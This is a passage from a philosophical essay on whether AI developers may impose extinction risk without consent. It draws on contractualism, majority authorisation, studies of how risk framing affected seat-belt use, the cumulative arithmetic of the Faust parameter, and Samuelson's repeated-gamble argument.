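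However, the objection shows that unanimous consent is unworkable as a general rule. Hansson observes that a veto helps little when every option puts somebody at risk. A patient whom AI might cure could veto a ban on AI, just as a healthy person could veto its development. One reply is that a ban leaves the patient with a disease that nobody imposed on her, while AI developers create a new danger. But a government that forbids a company to develop a cure does more than fail to help her.

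### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's answer begins with a presumption that nobody may expose other people to risk, and then looks for the conditions that override it. He tries five rules in turn, and keeps only the last. Under these rules, someone may expose a person to a risk only if:

1. a greater benefit outweighs it, whoever receives that benefit
2. a greater benefit to that person outweighs it
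3. either rule 2 is met, or several people run the same risk under a system that benefits her more than it endangers her
4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage
5. that system is also equitable

Hansson rejects the first rule because it would let a company poison its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained enough. The second would forbid driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip. The third permits driving because the pedestrian can drive too, but it does not cover exchanges of different risks, such as when you live near a factory whose product you never use and someone far away lives near the factory that makes the things you do use. The fourth permits this exchange, but it would also permit a society in which a protected class gains enormously from the dangerous work of a lower class that is only slightly better off than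 it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement.

Everyday risks feel different from the risk of extinction from AI because people impose them on each other and share the benefits. Drivers endanger each other and all get to drive. An AI company imposes a risk on a farmer who endangers nobody there, and it is unclear what share of the company's gains he would receive.

But Hansson's rule doesn't require consent, and a large enough benefit could satisfy it. Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds five years to every life. An 85-year-old woman would gain if she now expects to live another 5 years, because that would rise to 9. A 20-year-old man who now expects another 60 years would lose, because that would fall to 58.5. These numbers are invented, and he would gain too if success added 20 years. But even a benefit that everyone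 shares equally can leave some people worse off once the risk is counted, so anyone who uses this rule to justify AI has to show that it benefits each person, not just people on average.

### What one could justify to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is right if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this view, a form of contractualism, we compare the complaints of individuals without adding them together. If we can save one woman from death or any number of people from headaches, we must save the woman, because no one with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

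Contractualists disagree about whether to assess these complaints before or after people know what happened. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains the disagreement with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first will certainly save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

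If we judge by what happens afterwards, we should use the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die after receiving the second, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who walks with crutches. The second is better if we judge by each child's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts the value of a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0, which makes the first vaccine worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. If we chose the second, we could tell each child, whatever happened to her, that it was the best choice for her at the time.

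Both views have awkward consequences. Judging afterwards may require us to give up aviation and bridge building, because somebody eventually dies. Judging beforehand could permit painful medical experiments on a few people chosen at random, since everyone's prospects might improve if medicine advanced quickly enough. Scanlon rejected judging beforehand for this reason, but he later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

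Rüger thinks he should not have. He imagines 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is made of ordinary glass. A villain will either shoot the person in that box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom flying splinters will permanently disfigure. Rüger values a disfigured life at 9.5 and an unharmed one at 10. If we know that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists tell us to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and so an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. Judging beforehand, we would let him kill Zeta simply because we don't know which box she is in.

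Extinction is harder to judge afterwards than the vaccines are. We can expect the second vaccine to cause roughly 1,000 deaths, so we can consider the complaint of a child who dies. AI might kill everyone or no one. If we count the possible deaths in full, we must forbid every act with any chance of causing extinction, which by Häggström's reckoning includes crossing a street. If we give those deaths less weight because they are unlikely, we are already judging the act before we know its outcome.

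Judging complaints beforehand can, surprisingly, justify a risk to everyone when one person stands to gain enough. Suppose a woman of 30 has a year to live, and AI has a 50 percent chance of curing her and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. She could gain about 24 expected years if companies go ahead. A healthy man of the same age who gains nothing from AI would lose about five of his 50 remaining years. Her complaint against a ban is stronger than his complaint against AI. Contractualists do not add up complaints, so it makes no difference that billions of people are in his position. A contractualist can resist this conclusion by treating imposing a risk on people as worse than failing to rescue them. Frick himself thinks contractualism captures only part of what makes acts right, so the number of people at risk could still matter separately.

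Other contractualists have revised the theory in ways that matter for AI. Suikkanen judges acts after the fact but counts the risks people had to live under as well as the harms they suffered. On this view, people who survive the development of AI could still complain about the danger. Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* gives moral weight to the aims an act is consistent with, whatever the agent intends. A careful driver's conduct is consistent with the aim of keeping every pedestrian alive, and an AI company would have to show that its decision to race its rivals is consistent with the aim of keeping everyone alive.

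*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes weakening complaints according to the objective risk instead of the risk as people understand it. On this view, nobody had a complaint about the danger that the 1945 nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, because the objective chance was zero, even though the physicists did not know that. If a method of training AI is certain to produce a system that kills everyone, people have a full complaint against its use even if the engineers sincerely believe that the risk is 1 percent. This seems a good account of what people have at stake, but not of how developers should decide, since they can act only on the evidence they have.

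### Consent inferred from other choices

Wong distinguishes explicit consent from two substitutes for it, implied consent and hypothetical consent. People give implied consent to a risk if they have already accepted a sufficiently similar one. Wong cites Starr's work on revealed preferences as an example, and the argument that people who accept the risks of flying should accept the risks of AI relies on the same idea.

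Inferring consent to one risk from acceptance of another depends on a common measure showing that the two risks are similar, and on people applying the same values to both. Both conditions are hard to establish. A person may accept a one-in-a-million chance of death on the way to a beach and refuse the same chance from a factory that does nothing for her. Wong also objects that implied consent gives too much power to experts, who could infer the public's consent from their own risk tables without asking anyone.

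Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were fully rational and did not know their own place in society. Hansson doubts that it can settle questions of risk, because rational people can follow different rules. Some choose the option with the best average result, and others the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The first group might accept a small chance of extinction in exchange for very long lives, while the second would probably refuse, so whether people would consent depends largely on which rule they are assumed to follow.

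Wong adds that geoengineering could change the conditions in which people flourish, and even what it means to be human, so people's views about it will depend on their religion and their idea of a good life. The same is true of AI, perhaps more so, since some of its advocates hope to extend human life by centuries. Even if we could work out what a rational person would accept, a real person's refusal would still count. A doctor may not give a competent Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion against her will on the grounds that a rational patient would want one.

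### Authorisation by a majority

Wong thinks that people's preferred form of consent depends on their idea of democracy. People who believe that citizens should take part directly in decisions tend to want explicit consent, while those who prefer representative government may be satisfied if legitimate institutions decide for the public. Wong doesn't choose between these ideals, and warns researchers against assuming that explicit consent is the only kind.

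Geoengineering is probably the closest earlier case to AI, as Häggström also notes. If a government sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, nobody could opt out. Some critics call geoengineering undemocratic for that reason, but Wong replies that people who cannot decide directly may still consent in other ways. The Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for governing geoengineering, recommend that researchers notify and consult affected people wherever possible, and "ideally" obtain their consent beforehand. Wong also reports a worry that research builds institutional momentum and leads to deployment. If so, people should have a say before research begins, and the same argument would apply to training AI models as well as releasing them.

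Häggström argued in 2025 that informed consent in the medical sense does not work for whole societies. Giving each person a veto would stop technological progress, but without one, some people will face consequences they never agreed to, and Hansson thinks this should not be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole. He thinks they would need it even if nobody died, because advanced AI is likely to transform work and every other part of society. This consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well, and he finds that neither condition holds.

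Häggström became more specific in his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban, which even he might find "a bit much". He asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He criticises Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, for never mentioning consent in a paper that weighs the benefits of superintelligence for people alive today. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

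A majority's consent would be much better than nobody's, but the minority still would not have consented. If 60 percent of the world's people agreed, more than three billion would not have. We don't usually think a majority may play Russian roulette with everyone else's lives, even if its members risk their own too. Häggström's best defence is that somebody must decide for everyone, since a ban would also bind everyone. A majority vote then seems fairer than a decision by a few companies.

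Voters who refuse superintelligence this year can accept it later, but those who accept it may not live to change their minds. A patient, by contrast, can generally withdraw consent before the operation. This difference between refusing and accepting superintelligence is a reason to require more than a bare majority, as Häggström's word "solid" suggests. The reason is not decisive, because people who die during the delay cannot reverse it either.

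### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Lifting the ban would require both conditions, much as medical consent requires information and agreement, so scientists could not go ahead on their own authority.

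The statement does not say which public must give its buy-in, how large the majority must be, or who would count the votes. Americans make up about 4 percent of humanity, so even their unanimous support would be far from the global majority that Häggström wants. The phrase "public buy-in" also suggests that the public's role is to approve a plan somebody else has made. People who take part earlier could propose alternatives, such as slower development or systems built only for medicine.

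Scientists may also find it hard to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it. Defenders of the statement can answer that this calls for more safety research, and that those who want to take the risk should bear the burden of proof. A ban in one country could also let its rivals develop superintelligence while it holds back. This is a serious objection to a national ban but a much weaker one to an international ban, and it concerns whether a ban would work rather than whether companies may proceed without permission.

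Surveys suggest that the public has not given that permission. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, about 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the result, but the Australian survey that Noetel cites, on aviation safety standards for AI, supports the same conclusion.

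A survey is weak evidence of what people would authorise after a serious debate. Respondents bear no responsibility for the result, and many have thought little about the subject. "Proven safe" is also vague, since no technology is free of risk. Some respondents may mean a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and others would accept Aaronson's 2 percent if AI could cure their children. A question could count as a request for consent only if it gave a probability of disaster and made clear whether that covered one model, one year of development or the whole future of the technology.

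## Risk per trip, per year and per lifetime

A 2 percent chance of disaster is a much smaller risk if it covers the whole future of AI than if it covers one model and every later model adds its own 2 percent. The same danger can also seem larger or smaller depending on whether the figure is per trip, per year or per lifetime. In the 1970s three psychologists used this effect to explain why most American motorists did not wear seat belts.

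### One trip and 40,000 trips

In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that the chance of dying on any one car trip was 1 in 3.5 million. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years.

If p is the risk of dying on one trip and trips are independent, the chance of surviving n trips is (1 − p)^n, so the cumulative risk of death is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 3.5 million and n at 40,000, this comes to 1.1 percent, which the researchers rounded to 1 percent. They made the same calculation for disabling injuries, meaning those that last beyond the day of the accident. These happened about once in 100,000 trips, so the lifetime risk of at least one was 33 percent.

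For very small risks, adding up the risk of each trip gives nearly the same result as the formula. Both give 1.1 percent for death. For injuries, adding gives 40 percent, which is too high because it counts a person injured twice as two people.

The formula also applies the average risk to every driver. If half of all drivers never had accidents and the other half had twice the average risk, the share of people who suffer a disabling injury would fall from 33 to about 28 percent. The lifetime risk of death would hardly change.

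Journalists repeated the lifetime figure, not always accurately. In *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, Allman (1985) put the risk at about 1 in 4 million per trip over 50,000 trips, and wrote that about 1 in 140 people die in car accidents. But the first two numbers imply a lifetime risk of about 1 in 80.

Slovic and colleagues thought that motorists were deciding whether to wear a seat belt one trip at a time. Every safe trip without a belt rewards the driver, because he has avoided the trouble of buckling up and come to no harm. People also have a limited capacity for worry, so they ignore risks that seem close to zero.

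The researchers supported this with an earlier experiment, in which people played a farm management game and decided which hazards to insure against. Each policy cost $500, and each hazard had an expected loss of $495. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980, but only 33 percent insured against a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. The players seemed to care more about how likely a loss was than about how bad it would be.

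In the seat-belt paper the researchers tested the lifetime figures on 79 people, mostly students. They gave one randomly assigned group the risks of death and injury per trip, and the other group the risks over 40,000 trips. In the first group 4 of 41 people, about 10 percent, thought the information would change how often they wore a belt. In the second group 39 percent expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 54 percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second.

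However, the researchers also told the first group that seat belts were "just not necessary" because the risk was so small, and the second that wearing them was "quite important" because the risk was so high. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the numbers. It also measured only what people expected to do.

Another problem with the lifetime argument is that it includes the danger of 40,000 trips but leaves out the effort of fastening a belt 40,000 times. Suppose that fastening a belt takes five seconds and halves the risk of death, and that a fatal accident shortens the victim's life by 40 years. On one trip, a driver spends five seconds to gain an average of three minutes of life. Over 40,000 trips, he spends about 56 hours to gain about 2,000. Whichever unit he uses, he gains 36 times what he spends, so he should wear the belt. A change of unit is misleading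 if it enlarges the risk but leaves the burdens or benefits unchanged.

### Whether the lifetime message changed behaviour

The American government paid for two larger tests of the lifetime message. For *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) made television and radio announcements telling people that they would take more than 45,000 car trips in a lifetime and that one in three people would be seriously injured, although those injuries might last only a day or two.

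They randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Four groups each saw or heard one version of the lifetime message, and a fifth received all the versions repeatedly over a month. The other groups saw a film of accident survivors praising seat belts, a film about drunk driving, or nothing. Among people who received the lifetime message and were asked to compare its odds with their earlier beliefs, 53 percent said they had thought the risk was lower.

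The message seemed to work, judging by people's own reports. In the group that received it repeatedly, the share who said they wore belts more often was 28 percentage points larger than the share who said they wore them less. The difference was 15 points in the four groups that received one version and −2 points in the group that received no message.

The researchers also had a parking attendant secretly record who was wearing a belt. Overall belt use rose from 14.4 to 28.5 percent over the month, but the largest rise, 24 points, was in the group that had received no message. In the four groups that received one version of the message, it rose by 1 to 16 points. Schwalm and Slovic suggested that people might have guessed what the attendant was doing, or that the questionnaire had made them think about seat belts. Either way, the rise is not evidence that the lifetime message changed behaviour.

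Waller, Li and colleagues (1983), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*, then tested the finished announcements in North Carolina. People came to three meetings and, between the second and third, telephoned 15 times to hear their message again. An attendant handed out toasted almonds as the cars left so that he could look inside.

Between the first meeting and the third, seat belt use on arrival rose from 53 to 62 percent in the group that received the lifetime message. In a control group that watched a film about exercise, it rose from 32 to 50 percent. Waller and colleagues concluded that the messages had "no observable effect".

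Their samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Of the 18 people in the lifetime group who arrived at the first meeting not wearing a seat belt, 7 were wearing one when they arrived at the third. In the two control groups combined, 12 of 49 did the same. This difference could easily be due to chance, and a local seat-belt campaign was running at the same time.

In 1985 Slovic and colleagues still cited the 1982 study as suggesting that such messages could increase seat-belt use, although the people who received no message had improved more. Slovic himself was less hopeful by then. He told Allman that the advertisements had added "one more flop to an impressive list of failures". He supported making seat belts compulsory, and his editorial that January was called *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use*. He had good evidence, since a British law had raised belt use from 30–40 percent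 to at least 95 percent.

Drivers can wear seat belts, but ordinary people have no similar way to protect themselves from extinction, so the effect of lifetime figures on support for laws is probably more relevant than their effect on habits. The evidence for an effect on support is no better. In the 1982 study, support for fining people who did not wear belts had fallen after a month in every group that received a message. Lifetime figures can change how large a risk seems, but these studies give little reason to think they change behaviour or lasting opinions about regulation.

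### How people add up risks

People who hear only the annual risk often fail to work out what it means over many years. A "100-year flood" has a 1 percent chance in any given year. Slovic and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one over 25 years is 22 percent, and suggest that this larger figure may make flood insurance look more attractive.

The risk of contraceptive failure also accumulates over time. If a method fails 5 percent of couples each year, about 40 percent of couples who rely on it for ten years will have at least one unplanned pregnancy. In 1990 Harriet Shaklee and Baruch Fischhoff reported that many of the people they questioned did not realise that the risk grew with time, and that those who did usually underestimated how fast it grew.

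Later research supports telling people the total risk instead of asking them to calculate it. In 2006 Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found that people who were told the risk of flooding over 30 years thought it more dangerous than people who were told the risk for one year. In 2020 Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther reported experiments in which people were more willing to protect themselves from rare losses when the risk was stated over a longer period. The effect persisted when people made the choice repeatedly and saw the results. These findings are more encouraging than those of the seat-belt studies, though decisions in an experiment are easier to change than a habit.

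### Converting extinction risk into car trips

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. A car trip in the 1970s carried about 0.29 micromorts, and a year of driving about 229. A 10 percent chance of extinction is 100,000 micromorts for each person alive.

We can express the same 10 percent in car trips by setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to 0.1 and solving for n. This gives about 370,000 trips, or about 460 years of driving at 800 trips a year. American roads have become safer since the 1970s, so the equivalent today would be even longer.

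This conversion conveys how large a 10 percent risk is, but the same arithmetic can make a serious risk sound trivial. Suppose that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over the next ten years. Spread evenly over about 3,650 days, this is 2.7 micromorts a day, or roughly ten car trips at the 1970s rate. Ten car trips in a day doesn't sound dangerous. Yet over the decade, each person would face about the same risk of death as an American motorist of the 1970s faced in 44 years of driving.

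Both figures are accurate, so a writer can choose centuries of driving to alarm people or a day's travel to reassure them. Readers can protect themselves by asking for the total risk and the period it covers, and by checking that any benefits cover the same period.

### Lasting dangers and single transitions

Daily and annual figures are also misleading if the danger does not recur. A house on a flood plain with a 1 percent annual risk of flooding has a nearly 10 percent chance of flooding at least once in ten years. A patient who has an operation with a 1 percent risk of death faces that risk only once, so it would make no sense to describe it as 1 percent a year.

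Extinction risk from AI could follow either pattern. If the danger lies mainly in creating the first system that people cannot control, humanity faces the risk once and will be much safer if it survives. If it comes from living alongside powerful AI, which criminals could misuse or rival states could deploy carelessly, the danger lasts as long as such systems exist. AI may well pose both kinds of danger.

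Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade doesn't specify whether the risk is one-time or recurring. If the danger is a single transition that will be over by then, the total risk is about 10 percent. If the same risk returns every decade, the total reaches about 65 percent over a century.

An annual figure can make delay seem to reduce the risk even when the total stays the same. Suppose the transition to superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone whenever it happens. Spread over five years, that is about 2.1 percent a year, and over 20 years it is about 0.5 percent a year. The annual risk is three quarters lower, but the total is still 10 percent. Delay reduces the total only if people use the time to make the transition safer or decide not to go through with it.

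The philosopher David Thorstad argues that confusion over such units has led people to overstate the value of reducing extinction risk. Advocates often multiply a small reduction in risk by the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Häggström describes an example based on Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. The estimate assumes a billion people living century-long lives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of ten billion lives.

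Thorstad objects that these people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger. We would have to reduce the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries to secure such a future, but most proposals would reduce the risk only in this century.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which equals v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the expected gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v.

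If the risk is 10 percent per century, the expected value after survival is ten centuries. Halving this century's risk adds 5 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 5 percent of ten centuries, or half a century. Multiplying the same 5 points by ten million centuries would give 500,000 centuries, a million times too much.

The objection is much weaker if AI is a single transition. If the risk afterwards fell almost to zero, the future would be long, and reducing this century's risk would be worth nearly as much as the advocates think. But for humanity to have even a 50 percent chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to average about one in 14 million. Thorstad thinks people who expect the risk to fall that far need to give strong reasons.

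Thorstad's point affects how much we should value people who might live in the distant future, but it does not reduce the danger to people alive now. Häggström prefers to leave future generations out of the argument because he thinks AI threatens to kill everyone alive today, possibly by 2030.

### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defined his "Faust parameter" in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), when he was working on safety at OpenAI, as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He would accept a risk of up to 2 percent. The name comes from the legend of a scholar who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge.

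Aaronson's 2 percent was the risk he would tolerate, but some readers took it for his estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. A person could consistently accept a 2 percent risk while believing that the actual risk was 50 percent, in which case they ought to oppose AI development. Aaronson later estimated that the race to build generative AI had about a 2 percent chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. Because the two figures match, people have been more likely to confuse them.

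His view may have changed. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as others and that the least he could do was update.

Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a limit on the total risk from continued AI development. If companies applied it to each new model separately, he warns, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after "a few dozen releases".

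At a 2 percent risk per release, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n. That is 82 percent after 10 releases, just over 50 percent after 34, 49 percent after 35 and 13 percent after 100.

This calculation is correct only if each release still carries a 2 percent risk after humanity has survived all the earlier ones. That would be true if the risks were independent, like those of separate car trips. But a company builds its models with similar methods, and its rivals use similar methods to some extent, so the risks may be closely related.

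At one extreme, there is a 2 percent chance that the usual training methods produce models that kill everyone, in which case the first release is fatal. Otherwise, no release is. The total risk after 35 releases is then still 2 percent. At the other extreme, at most one of the 35 releases can be fatal and each has a 2 percent chance of being that one, so the total risk is 70 percent. Häggström's figure of about 51 percent lies between the two.

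Surviving a few weak models is little evidence that a much stronger one will be harmless, just as a bridge that has carried cyclists may still collapse under a lorry. If each model is more capable than the last, the risk per release could rise, and the total risk after 35 releases could pass 70 percent.

Releases may also be the wrong thing to count. Many are small improvements to an existing model and add almost no risk, while a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe before the company releases it.

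Häggström's warning is still sound, and Aaronson can accept it without giving up his 2 percent. If he would accept a total risk of 2 percent across 35 equally risky and independent releases, the limit for each is about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. A company that took a 2 percent risk on its first model would reach the limit for all 35 releases, leaving no room for further risk from its own later models or any other company's.

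## Repeated gambles and gambles played once

Repetition makes a small chance of death add up over a lifetime, but it can also make a risky bet look safe. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet in which they would win $200 if a coin landed on the side they named and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he was willing to make 100 such bets.

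The colleague expected the law of large numbers to protect him. According to this theorem, the average result of many independent bets approaches the expected value of one bet, here a gain of $50. He would lose money overall only if he won three or fewer of ten bets, or 33 or fewer of 100.

| Bets | Average gain | Largest possible loss | Chance of losing money overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $100 | 50% |
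| 2 | $100 | $200 | 25% |
| 10 | $500 | $1,000 | 17% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.04% |

The largest possible loss grows with the number of bets, but a large loss becomes very unlikely. Wedell and Böckenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, put the chance of losing $1,000 or more over 100 bets at less than 1 in 25,000. A gamble with everyone's survival is more like the single toss that the colleague refused, except that the losers could not recover from the loss.

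### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. Samuelson's argument applies to people who maximise expected utility. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to a person, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An extra $100 usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so someone can reasonably refuse a bet that would make him money on average.

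Samuelson proved that a person who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth within some range should also refuse any series of such independent bets that keeps his wealth within that range. Suppose he has played 99 bets and one remains. Whatever he has won or lost, he would rather stop. A contract for 100 bets forces him to play the last one, so it is worse for him than a contract for 99. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to a single bet, which is worse than none.

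Over 100 bets, the colleague's wealth could fall by as much as $10,000 or rise by as much as $20,000. He would have to be extraordinarily cautious to refuse the bet at every level of wealth in this range. Each refusal means that the next $200 would add less utility than the last $100 did, so a dollar must lose at least half its value to him with every $300 he gains. After a gain of $3,000, a dollar would be worth about a thousandth as much to him. If he were this cautious at every level of wealth, he would also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning a billion dollars. The economist Matthew Rabin made this kind of argument famous in 2000.

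Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if the single bets became acceptable at higher incomes, and if losses did not become infinitely painful at lower ones. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, can produce this result. *Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Liu and Colman, 2009) gives the example of a person who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. He refuses a single bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, because its value to him is ½ × 200 − ½ × 225 = −12.5 (the paper gives −25). He accepts two such bets, because together they are worth +37.5 to him. If he wins the first, he is happy to play the second, which can only leave him $100 or $400 ahead, so the condition of Samuelson's theorem fails.

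Samuelson's colleague was more cautious than this, because he said he would also refuse two bets. To refuse two, a person has to weigh losses more than three times as heavily as gains. Someone who weighs them four times as heavily would refuse one or two bets but accept three, provided he measures his gains and losses from the wealth he started with. If he instead measures from his current wealth after every toss, he will refuse each bet.

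Samuelson's conclusion often holds for people whose caution declines smoothly as they get richer, as economists usually assume. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, shows that for small bets, such people need more wealth to accept a longer series, and his calculations for larger bets give the same pattern. With one standard utility function, a person needs wealth of at least $401, including future earnings, to accept one bet with Samuelson's stakes and $1,103 to accept eleven. Almost everyone has enough to accept the single bet. Whelan requires at least $1,101 for eleven bets, since eleven losses would cost $1,100, so the people who turn down the longer series are those it could leave with almost nothing.

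The colleague explained that he was virtually sure to come out ahead. This suggests a different rule, to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Samuelson notes that someone following this rule would accept a bet with a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 percent chance of losing a million, which few people could afford to do.

The rule can also produce circular rankings. Suppose two bets are independent. Bet X offers a 51 percent chance of winning $1 and a 49 percent chance of losing $100, and bet Z offers a 51 percent chance of losing $1 and a 49 percent chance of winning $100. The rule ranks X above not betting, and not betting above Z. But it also ranks Z above X, because Z gives the better result unless X wins $1 and Z loses $1, which happens 26 percent of the time.

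Applied to AI, the rule would permit a 10 percent chance of extinction, or even a 49 percent chance, in exchange for a slightly better life if we survive.

### How people choose

The psychologist Lola Lopes sided with the colleague in 1981. She concluded from his example that maximising expected utility "is simply not sensible", and wrote in 1996 that she would "neither repent nor recant". She supported her view with a simulation of the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. In Samuelson's version, the prize is $1 if heads comes on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

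A business that sold such a game for $100 would eventually go bankrupt. Lopes simulated 100 of these businesses, each selling the game a million times, and 90 were still in profit at the end. The loss implied by the expected value can therefore take far longer to appear than any business will last.

Many people share the colleague's preferences. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman asked roughly 500 Americans online whether they would accept Samuelson's coin flip. Only 25 percent would accept one flip, while 49 percent would accept 100. The reported effect size implies that about 29 percent accepted 100 flips but refused one, and about 5 percent accepted one but refused 100. Half of the participants refused the 100 flips even though 100 flips are very unlikely to lose money. According to Chambers (2025), in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, Li and Feldman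 tried to replicate 17 classic results, including this one. Eleven held up, three held up in part and three did not.

Some people refuse a long series of gambles because they don't realise what the overall result will probably be. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in *Risk Aversion or Myopia* (1999) that many people who declined repeated plays accepted them after seeing the distribution of final results. Workers also put more of their retirement savings into shares when they saw long-term returns rather than one-year returns. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon* (2005), Klos, Weber and Weber asked business students to judge gambles played 1, 5 or 50 times. The students knew that the spread of possible results grows with repetition, but their sense of risk depended more on how likely they thought a loss was.

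People may also ignore the long run when they could take it into account. Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky report in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992) that people sometimes reject a single play of a gamble but accept repeated plays. But when one gamble stands out from a larger set, people tend to judge it by itself. Physicians also make different choices when they consider cases one by one than when they consider them as a group.

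Other researchers have tested whether repetition brings choices closer to expected utility theory. Many people prefer a certain $60 to an 80 percent chance of $100, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $100 to a 25 percent chance of $60. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both probabilities are divided by four. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the first implies that the utility of $60 is more than 80 percent of the utility of $100, and the second implies that it is less.

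Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, found that this kind of inconsistency disappeared when people would play each gamble ten times. A similar inconsistency with very small probabilities disappeared when they would play each gamble 100 times. Keren (1991), in *Additional tests of utility theory under unique and repeated conditions*, found that five plays were enough to make the first inconsistency disappear.

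Later evidence that repeated play makes choices more consistent is weaker. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, ran seven studies with 2,391 participants. In the six studies where the same people faced both choices, 56 percent made the inconsistent pair of choices for gambles played once, and 48 percent did for gambles played 10 or 100 times. Encouraging people to think about the long run made no reliable difference.

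Wedell and Böckenholt studied preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. For example, many people choose a 94 percent chance of $9 over a 31 percent chance of $32, but would demand more money to give up the second bet. In one experiment, 90 students chose between such bets and priced them for 1, 10 and 100 plays. Excluding pairs they priced equally, the students made this reversal in 41 percent of cases for a single play and 24 percent for 100 plays. But the opposite reversal rose from 9 to 16 percent, so the two kinds together fell only from 50 to 40 percent.

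Liu and Colman found that repetition also makes people less wary of unknown odds. They asked 69 students in Taiwan to imagine guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One held 50 red and 50 green balls and paid 500 Taiwan dollars for a correct guess, while the other held an unknown mixture and paid 600. The unknown mixture was chosen by 32 percent of students for a single draw and 51 percent for 100 draws. Extinction risk from AI has unknown odds and nobody can repeat the gamble, so from these results we would expect people to be cautious about it, though the results do not show that the caution is justified.

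### Whether expected value needs a long run

People usually care about expected value because it predicts the average result of many plays, but a gamble played once has only one result. Samuelson's single bet has an expected gain of $50, but nobody can win exactly $50 from it. Critics such as Lopes conclude that expected value is a poor guide to a gamble that will never be repeated.

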